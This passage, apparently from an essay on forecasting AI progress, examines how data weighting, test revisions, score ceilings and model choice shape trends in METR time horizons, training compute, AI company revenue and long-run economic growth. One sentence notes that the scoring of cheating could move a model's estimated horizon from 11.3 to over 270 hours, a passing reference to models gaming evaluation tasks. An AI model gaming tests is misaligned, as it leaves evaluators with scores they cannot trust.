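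Short periods suit short lead times, and longer periods suit longer lead times if the record contains enough periods. For economic data, a 1995 study cited by Athanasopoulos and colleagues suggested that quarters are perhaps the best compromise. AI forecasters rarely have enough data for long periods. METR's record since the start of 2024 covers less than three full years, so yearly averages would leave almost no points to fit. It makes more sense to use individual models to forecast a few months ahead, and to check forecasts one or two years ahead against quarterly or half-yearly values. Yearly periods suit records that go back decades, such as those of training compute. The M3 gains may not carry over fully to AI, because the M3 series had regular spacing and often a seasonal pattern, while AI releases are irregular.

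### When models come out more often

Irregular releases can make steady progress look uneven. Suppose the frontier gains one point a month, and developers release a model every four months until month 32, then one every month. Each model's score is the number of months since the start, so the scores in the first three years are 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 32, followed by 33, 34 and 35.

The table compares three ways of calculating the frontier's average score in each year.

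| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | First rise | Second rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count each release once | 4 | 16 | 31 | 12 | 15 |
| Count each day once, holding the last record | 4 | 16 | 28.5 | 12 | 12.5 |
| Count each day once, with a line between records | 6 | 18 | 30 | 12 | 12 |

Counting by release makes progress seem to speed up by 25%, because four of the third year's six models came out in its last four months. If monthly releases continue through the fourth year, the average by release rises by only 10.5, and progress seems to slow. Counting by day and carrying each record forward until the next one removes most of the error. A little remains because the latest record is less out of date when releases are more frequent.

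A straight line fitted to the individual scores would still rise by 12 points a year under either weighting, since every score lies on the line. The weighting matters when scores contain errors. If a change in the test wrongly adds 3 points to the score of each of the last four models, the line rises by 13.1 points a year when every release counts equally, and by 12.6 when each model is weighted by the number of days it held the record. The error has less effect in the second case because the four models make up a third of the releases but only a ninth of the days.

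Counting by day gives the newest model very little weight, although that model is the best evidence of the current pace. It also turns the 12 measurements from the three years into more than a thousand daily values, so a statistical test that treats the days as independent will find breaks in pure noise. Repeating an analysis with both weightings, as Epoch did in its study of acceleration, shows whether the result depends on the weighting.

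### The eras of training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has one of the longest records of any measure in AI, but estimates of its growth have varied widely. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez at OpenAI studied 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) tried to resolve the disagreement with data on 123 systems going back to 1952.

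| Models | Period | Doubling time in months | Growth factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 15 systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| Lyzhov's extended set | 2018–2020 | over 24 | under 1.4 |
| Sevilla, all models | 1952–2009 | 21.3 | 1.5 |
| Sevilla, all models | 2010–2022 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Sevilla, all models | 2010–2016 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Sevilla, all models | 2016–2022 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Sevilla, regular-scale models | 2016–2022 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
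| Sevilla, large-scale models | 2016–2022 | 10.7 | 2.2 |

AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, explains much of the gap between the first two rows. It used far more compute than any earlier system. It came near the end of OpenAI's period, which raised the measured growth rate, and at the start of Lyzhov's, which lowered it. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate, the record would have grown by a factor of more than 500 between the two systems.

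Sevilla and colleagues divided the record of training compute into three eras. The trend clearly changed around 2010, when deep learning took off. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 16 to 31 months before the change and 5 to 6 months after it. The exact boundary hardly matters, since starting the second era in 2012 instead of 2010 changes its doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

The third era is much less certain. It begins in late 2015 with AlphaGo, when large companies started training some models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others. Sevilla and colleagues first decided by eye which models belonged to this group, then chose a numerical threshold to match, and they weren't confident in the distinction. When all models are analysed together, the doubling time rises from 5.3 months before 2016 to 6.7 after, but the intervals overlap so much that there may have been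 no change. When the large models are separated, compute for the rest grows at almost the old pace, and compute for the large ones grows more slowly.

Even among record-setting models, the trend after 2015 depends on whether AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master are included. Compute doubled about once a year with them, but about as fast as between 2010 and 2015 without them. The trend also varies by type of model. From 2009 to 2022, compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models and every 6.0 months for vision models, while game-playing systems followed no consistent trend.

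The large-scale group was the most relevant to a forecaster in 2022 who wanted to predict the size of the largest training run three years later. Its doubling time implied growth by a factor of 10 over that period, compared with 69 for regular-scale models. But that doubling time was estimated from only 19 models, with a 95% interval of 8 to 26 months. The regular-scale trend used three times as many models, but most of them were not among the largest. When the choice of models changes the forecast this much, publishing both forecasts is safer than picking one.

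### How total revenue can speed up by itself

The mix of companies can change a trend in the same way as the mix of models. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025, and an annualized 8 in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and Anthropic's by about 10, so Anthropic's rising share of the total would have increased the combined growth rate even if neither company had grown faster than before.

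In the following example, the larger company starts with revenue of 95 and grows by a factor of 3.5 every year. The smaller one starts with 5 and grows by a factor of 10.

| Year | Larger company | Smaller company | Total | Smaller company's share | Growth factor of the total over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 100 | 5% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 333 | 50 | 383 | 13% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 1,164 | 500 | 1,664 | 30% | 5.5 |
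| 3 | 4,073 | 5,000 | 9,073 | 55% | 7.1 |

Neither company speeds up, but the total does every year. Its growth factor is an average of the two companies' factors, weighted by their shares at the start of the year:

growth of total = 3.5 × (1 − w) + 10 × w

where w is the smaller company's share. As w approaches 1, the growth factor approaches 10 and stops rising.

This explains only part of the acceleration in Todd's figures. If the two companies' revenues grew by factors of 3.5 and 10 in 2025 and their total revenue grew by 4.7, Anthropic had about 18% of the total at the start of the year and 39% at the end. With the same growth factors, the total would grow by about 6 in 2026, not 8, so at least one company's growth must also have sped up. Todd reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annual rate of 81 times in the first three months of 2026, which means it tripled. He doubts this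 can last, because there isn't enough computing power to serve that many customers.

A long-term forecast depends heavily on whether Anthropic can keep its faster growth once it has no more market share to take. If Anthropic and OpenAI have equal revenue today and each keeps its long-run growth rate, their combined revenue grows by a factor of 521 in three years. If Anthropic slows to OpenAI's rate, the factor is 43. Extending the 2025 growth of the total gives a factor of 104, which amounts to assuming, without a stated reason, that Anthropic slows partway to OpenAI's rate. Over three months, the highest of these forecasts is only 15% above the lowest.

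Splitting a total into its parts is most useful for long forecasts, if each part has a steadier trend than the whole. A capability frontier needs different treatment because it is the best score, not a sum. A developer that improves faster than the others does not affect the frontier until it takes the lead, and then the frontier's slope changes immediately.

### Ten thousand years of economic growth

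The choice of period has its largest effect in a dispute about the world economy. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) notes that output per person in the United States has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings may have taken thousands of years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) likewise contrasts 150 years of steady growth in the richest economies with 10,000 years of acceleration.

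Part of the contrast comes from comparing different quantities. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If output per person grew by 1.7% a year throughout, growth in total output fell from about 4.6% to 2.4%. A forecaster would therefore see steady growth in output per person but a slowdown in total output.

Roodman fitted a model to world output since 10,000 BCE. Leaving out its random shocks, the model is roughly

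growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world output and s and B come from the data. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, and output becomes infinite on a finite date. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 1.46, so each doubling takes only 68% as long as the one before. After the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next ones would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and all the later doublings together would be over by about 2060. Roodman's median date is even earlier, 2047, because his fitted curve implies faster growth today than the economy has actually had.

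He reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, not as a literal forecast. The economy could grow far faster, most plausibly because of AI, or it could collapse. Caution is reasonable, because an earlier forecast of this kind failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve had fitted the past well, but people began having fewer children as they grew richer, and by 2020 population growth had slowed to about 1% a year.

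Hanson (2000) modelled the same history as a sum of exponential curves, each with its own constant growth rate, instead of using a continuously rising rate. Four curves fitted the data with an average error below 2%. Farming and then industry correspond to the faster-growing company in the revenue example, but over a far longer period. Output never becomes infinite in Hanson's model, but the model doesn't support a forecast of steady growth either. Extending the pattern of past transitions, he suggested that the next mode of growth could double output in days or weeks.

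Both models rely on very poor data. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces the economist Michael Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE, published in a classic 1993 paper, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Comparing several datasets helps less than it seems to, because they share sources. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that both Kremer and the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on the same 1978 atlas for early populations.

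Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but found almost no evidence that this continued an earlier acceleration. A single transition from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well. It would also produce a positive B in a fit to the whole record, since growth was slow while the economy was small and fast once it was large. When he used only population data up to 1700, his interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so he couldn't rule out plain exponential growth.

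In the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman accepted that growth may have sped up in episodes. The economy in 1820 was surprisingly large compared with what his own model predicted when fitted to data up to 1700. But he argued, citing Hanson's forecast, that episodes don't make future acceleration unlikely. He also objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, although any value above zero is enough for growth to keep accelerating.

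Another commenter asked how to weight the record. Ten thousand years of data contain less than 67 times as much evidence as 150 years, despite covering 67 times as long a period. If the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, each period should be weighted by how many times the economy doubled, and in most years before 1500 it barely grew. The commenter considered the 500 years after 1500 roughly as informative as the 11,500 before. Weighting by doublings gives less weight to the unreliable ancient estimates and more to recent decades, in which growth has not accelerated.

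Because the early data are weak, the case for using the long record depends mostly on an explanation of why growth sped up. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* describes a feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop weakened once families stopped having more children as they got richer, and models of this kind are consistent with the lack of any rise in growth since 1880. If that is right, the last 150 years are the better guide for as long as people do the research. If AI systems could do it instead, more output could again support more researchers, and the older record would become relevant despite its age.

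## How reliable the oldest and newest measurements are

The oldest data in a series are often unreliable. The early population figures used to estimate ten thousand years of economic growth are an extreme case. METR's time horizons cover only seven years, but their oldest values are also unreliable, and the newest come from models too capable for the test to measure well.

Errors at the two ends do the most damage to a fitted line. The usual least-squares slope is

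slope = Σ(t − t̄)y / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the date of each point, t̄ is the average date and y is the logarithm of the measured value. The further a point lies from the average date, the more it influences the slope. Suppose one of the eight invented values from the beginning is twice what it should be. If it is the fifth value, the line's forecast for three years after the last point is 18% too high. If it is the last, the forecast is 89% too high, and if it is the first, 37% too low.

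### Three models and 66 very short tasks

METR's record includes only three models from before 2023: GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. GPT-2's horizon is about two seconds, so an error of one second matters as much on a logarithmic scale as an error of four hours in an eight-hour task. The short tasks are also a different kind of work from the long ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* describes them as 66 single-step tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds. A line from GPT-2 to the latest models therefore puts answering a simple question and finishing a day or more of programming on the same trend.

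Witkin's main objection is to the human times for the longer tasks. METR had 286 successful attempts for 97 of these tasks, or about three per task. Most of the people who attempted them came from its staff's professional network, and METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, though it also paid bonuses for speed. These are good reasons to doubt the level of the horizons, but weaker reasons to doubt the growth rate. The slope on a logarithmic scale changes only if the times are too long by a different factor for short tasks than for long ones.

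Old models are also hard to retest. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it retested only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available. METR carried over the old values for the three oldest models, which would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

### How two revisions moved the trend

The January revision lowered the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 320. Between those two models, the horizon doubled 5.1 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones. Over about 750 days, that is one doubling every 147 days on the old tasks and every 116 days on the new ones. About nine-tenths of the difference comes from the change in GPT-4's horizon. The doubling time in METR's fit to all models since 2023 changed similarly, from 165 days to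 131.

METR also replaced the software that runs the tests. On the old tasks, the new software lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. Of the five models METR compared, only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates, and both did better with the old software.

The March revision moved the trend slightly the other way, and had a much smaller effect than the change of tasks. METR had been penalising steep success curves, which made every curve a little too flat. When a model can do most of the tasks, most of its data come from successes, and a flatter curve through them falls to 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore raised the horizons of the strongest models and tended to lower those of the weakest. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell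 by the full 20% and GPT-4's stayed the same, the doubling time between them would rise from 116 to 122 days.

### Why estimates explode near the ceiling

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. It has few tasks that the newest models usually fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than about 30 hours. METR timed people on five of those 31 tasks and estimated the length of the rest.

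As a simplified example, suppose the hardest tasks in a test are ten that each take a person 20 hours, and the success curve is as steep as in the earlier example (β = 0.86).

| Tasks solved out of ten | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon in hours | 20 | 32 | 54 | 100 | 257 | No upper limit |

A model that solves seven of these tasks on average will often solve six or eight by luck, which moves its estimated horizon to 32 or 100 hours.

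Real estimates behave similarly. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. The ceiling also magnifies the effect of scoring decisions, so the treatment of cheating could move GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate from 11.3 hours to over 270.

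Even the easiest tasks affect the result, and better scores on them can lower the 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on trivial tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and the test had no tasks longer than 30 hours to show where the curve should fall. The 80% horizon, by contrast, almost doubled, to over two hours.

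### Acceleration that a ceiling can create or hide

Errors in the human times probably make the newest models look better than they are. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks rank among the longest because their times were overestimated, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. To correct for this, METR added artificial noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, while the horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

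The next table shows how much the correction would matter over a long and a short window. It starts from Lee's rounded horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5.

| Growth up to Opus 4.6, starting from | Doubling time without the correction | Doubling time with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 141 days | 155 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 91 days | 135 days |

The correction removes most of what seems to be a large speed-up in growth since GPT-5. Epoch also found a speed-up on its mathematics index and the ECI, so the broader case for one doesn't depend on this one model, but six months of horizons near the ceiling add little to that case.

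A ceiling on test scores can also hide acceleration. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. GPT-4 later reached 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Someone who extrapolated from the last three scores would conclude that progress had nearly stopped.

METR's chart may omit the strongest models, because METR publishes only estimates it considers reliable, and these are hard to make for time horizons above 16 hours. If the missing models were above the trend, a line fitted to the others will be too flat. A result of "at least 16 hours" is still useful, but a forecaster should enter it in the fit as a lower bound, not as 16.

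In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that the ceiling is a problem only at the 50% level, because the same tasks leave plenty of room at 80%. This is a good reason to follow the 80% horizon as well. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, far shorter than the longest tasks. If that is right, the model had already passed the 3.4 hours that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected for the end of 2026. But the 80% horizon depends heavily on occasional failures on easy tasks, and METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could double it for recent models.

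### Longer and less tidy tasks

Longer tasks would raise the limit on what can be measured, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to spend that long on a task.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, METR's slower trend gives 14 to 15 hours for Astra's release in early September, and the faster one gives about 49. A 40-hour week is much closer to the faster trend. This is some of the best evidence that fast growth continued through the summer, although the test has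 changed again, and a change of tasks has already moved the trend once.

The update also included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's original study showed a similar weakness, as no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of its tasks.

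Another way to avoid a ceiling is to use a task that nobody can finish. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, where people needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The measure has no maximum, but its minimum is zero, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, which leaves too few useful values to calculate a growth rate.

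### What a series needs before anyone extends it

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones and ended up auditing the data instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and argues that a dated forecast should specify:

- exactly what it predicts
- which version of a test it uses, and how that version relates to earlier ones
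- the model, tools, scoring method and computing budget behind each result
- how many systems have data on both the supposed cause and the outcome
- how far the results depend on the same source
- a backtest with rules fixed in advance.

Many forecasts don't meet these requirements. Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon, so forecasts of how horizons grow with compute rest on very little data. None of the 35 open-weight systems (those whose developers release the model itself) has a METR horizon. Most of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026, have no compute estimate. METR's time horizons also supply 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, so an error in METR's method would affect most of them.

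Costa also tests how METR's January tasks relate to the old ones, using seven models measured on both:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, the new tasks multiply every horizon by the same factor and do not change the growth rate. Costa estimates β at 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so a fourfold gap between two models on the old tasks becomes a gap of about 5.3 times on the new ones. METR's old estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Dividing it by 1.21 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR found on the new tasks, so most of the faster growth came from changing the test. Costa calculates that METR would need about 31 models measured on both versions to reliably detect even a 10% change in scale.

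The audit is a preprint by a single author who chose the systems, so its percentages may not hold for AI data in general. Costa accepts that a forecaster who extrapolates horizons by release date doesn't need compute estimates. But anyone who combines old and new horizons has to account for the change of scale.

### Minutes at work, days on the test

A precise test can be a poor guide to how useful AI is at work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks from their own staff. Naam calculates from these data that AI reaches 80% success on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam argues that this gap is widening because OpenAI's 80% figure has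 grown slowly since June.

OpenAI's results look better on longer tasks. OpenAI estimates that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October, in addition to the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours. A rough check is to draw METR's S-shaped curve through the two success rates for each month, treating the two groups of tasks as about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes long.

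| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% values are especially uncertain because they are far below the lengths of the tasks in the data, though the October value happens to match Naam's. The agents got much better at long tasks while still failing too many short ones. So Naam is probably right that reliable work is improving slowly, but growth at the 50% level was fast in the same data.

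Part of the gap in level comes from how people measure task length. METR's times come from people new to each project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A factor of ten would reduce the gaps of 33 and 41 to about three and four. A constant gap only delays progress. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 33 takes about 20 months to close, so the growth rate matters more for a long forecast than today's gap.

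Workplace data are harder to compare over time than results on a fixed test, because staff choose which tasks to give to AI. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain some of the improvement. Agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. If monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of a mix of these two kinds of task, average success would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. The data can also understate improvement if staff give better agents harder work.

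OpenAI's two reports don't form a single series. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* says that in the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, and OpenAI had also updated its method.

AI can be useful to researchers even when its reliability is low. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 respondents preferred working with the newest internal model over having a 2024 model and a mid-career engineer's help. Workplace results are more relevant than METR's tests for forecasting how much research AI can do unsupervised, but a few months of data with a changing mix of tasks can't support a forecast several years ahead.

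### Weighting points by their precision

An ordinary fit gives every point the same weight, however uncertain it is. A better fit gives each point the weight

weight = 1/(s² + e²)

where s is the usual scatter of models around the trend and e is the measurement error of that point, both in doublings. A 95% interval from L to U spans about 3.92 standard errors, so e is roughly log₂(U/L)/3.92. The table assumes that s is half a doubling.

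| Model | 95% interval | Error in doublings | Weight (Claude 3.7 Sonnet = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 0.54 | 82 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 to 106 minutes | 0.44 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 117 to 480 minutes | 0.52 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 to 729 minutes | 0.54 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 to 66 hours | 0.95 | 39 |

Opus 4.6 is the newest of these models and gets the least weight. GPT-4's weight is probably too high, because its interval doesn't fully account for changes to the test. The January revision changed the value for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 1.2 doublings, about twice its measurement error. Values carried over from an older test, such as GPT-2's, need a larger e for the same reason.

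In the eight-point example, if the last value is double the true value, giving it 40% of the weight of the others makes the three-year forecast 40% too high instead of 89%. These weights don't determine how far back the estimation window should reach, since a precise measurement from before a break in the trend may describe a pace that has ended. Within the window, the newest point should get extra weight only if it is also well measured.

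## Forecasting several years ahead

Even a precisely measured slope describes only past growth. METR's time horizon has risen because developers kept adding computing power and finding better algorithms, and forecasters who extend the trend in a straight line assume that both will continue at the same pace. This assumption is usually safe over six months but may be wrong over five years. Long-range forecasters therefore often model the causes of a trend and ask how long each can last.

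Forecasters can also choose a period based on what caused the growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses METR's doubling time since 2023, 131 days, instead of the 196 days since 2019, because the later period better matches the time in which developers have applied their best models to research. It also uses an estimate that better algorithms produced 46% of the growth in time horizons and extra computing power the rest. If computing power grew half as fast and algorithms kept improving as before, the growth rate would fall by 27%. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

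### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out the combined effect. They assume that a model's time horizon Y depends only on its effective compute, which is its training compute C multiplied by the efficiency A of its algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which need computing power of their own:

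rate of change of A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the computing power for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E, which Whitfill and colleagues expect to take only months. If developers also divide computing power between training and experiments in fixed proportions, then

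growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total computing power

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute.

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and computing power both grew at roughly constant rates. Under these assumptions, this could happen only if γ stayed constant. If γ remains constant, the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth of computing power halves the growth of the time horizon.

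Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, ten times as much training compute multiplies the time horizon by 2.8 if the algorithms stay the same. If experiments also get ten times as much compute, the algorithms eventually become about nine times as efficient, and the time horizon grows by a factor of 7.7 in total.

They checked whether γ is constant in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose in a nearly straight line for each family as training compute increased, over a roughly 10,000-fold range. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had split compute between model size and data. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families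 and the lines flatten slightly at the top.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing power, which the press reported in September 2025. In that projection, computing power grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The 50% time horizon then reaches one month of work in 2033, instead of 2029 under a simple extrapolation. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

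The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late.

Whitfill and colleagues also tested two of their assumptions. When they counted researchers as well as computing power, halving the growth of computing power cut growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. When they let γ fall as models got larger, the delays grew much longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% was delayed by seven years instead of two.

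Newer results have already made some of these dates outdated, because the forecast started from METR's slower trend. If GPT-6 Astra could handle tasks of about 40 hours in September 2026, as reported, a one-month horizon is about two doublings away. It would arrive in spring 2027 at the recent pace and in late 2027 at the old one, before OpenAI expected the slowdown to begin. A slowdown is more likely to delay the 80% milestone. In recent models the 80% horizon has been about a tenth of the 50% horizon, which would put it at about four hours, more than five doublings short of a month of work. Even without a slowdown, it would not reach a month until spring 2028 at the recent pace or late 2029 at the old one.

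The biggest assumption is that computing power, not labour, limits research. This rules out the possibility that AI researchers speed up progress without many more chips.

### Three curves through the same data

Whether growth slows, holds or speeds up depends on which causes dominate. Forecasters have fitted all three kinds of curve to METR's data.

METR's exponential curve is the simplest to explain. The time horizon grows exponentially if computing power and algorithms both improve by a constant percentage each year and the horizon responds to them in a constant way. The curve accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon among the models in METR's original study (R² = 0.98). The main objection is that spending can't keep growing several times faster than the economy. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts when AI will automate coding and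 then AI research, offers a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. By that rule, METR's trend since 2019 would last until about 2034, but the faster pace since 2024 would last only until late 2029.

Doublings of the time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises by a nearly constant amount each time task length doubles. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models' horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025.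 Horizon growth has not slowed since, which suggests that the models' underlying ability has been improving faster than before.

The case for levelling off comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. Their explanation is that progress comes from separate techniques, each of which improves quickly at first and then runs out. They describe the time horizon as a product of two parts:

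horizon = γ₁ × base ability × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning ability)

Each ability follows an S-shaped curve over time, and reasoning ability is zero for models without reasoning training. In the fit, base ability passed the midpoint of its curve in November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to reach its midpoint in June 2026. Without another breakthrough of similar size, the time horizon then levels off.

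Ge and colleagues also fitted one S-shaped curve to the whole record, with a midpoint on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in the time horizon itself, while METR's exponential was fitted to minimise errors in its logarithm. On their measure, missing a two-hour horizon by 20% counts as much as mistaking a one-minute horizon for 25 minutes, so the few newest models determine the result. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that their curves have more parameters, and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

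Later models give a better test of the curve. An S-shaped curve of this kind reaches half its maximum at its midpoint, which here is June 2025. The frontier was then between o3's 94 minutes and GPT-5's 138, so the maximum should be roughly three to four and a half hours. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, but the data Ge and colleagues used ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the month their paper appeared.

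The two-part curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then falls below it. Continuing METR's seven-month trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a time horizon of less than six hours on that date. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in May, so both curves were too low before they separated. This doesn't refute the broader idea that progress depends on new techniques, but that idea is hard to refute because its supporters can add another S-shaped curve whenever progress continues.

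Growth could be faster than exponential if AI speeds up AI research. Better models would help researchers build the next models sooner, and those models would help even more. The AI Futures Project also gives a reason that doesn't depend on AI doing research. An AI system that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and no exponential reaches infinity, so each doubling must eventually get easier than the last.

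METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, mostly through AI assistance, and this supports the first reason. Evidence for the second is weaker. Nguyen and Fithian found that each doubling of task length beyond 30 minutes added about the same difficulty, although METR's set had no tasks longer than about 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues had found that an exponential fitted the early record substantially better than a curve that reaches infinity. In Epoch's later backtest, several accelerating curves did well, but a jump followed by steady growth did best.

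Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, doubted in December 2025 that the recent speed-up was the start of such a curve. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including some for which no theory predicts a rise to infinity. He thought the rapid growth of reinforcement learning was a more likely cause, and he didn't expect that growth to last.

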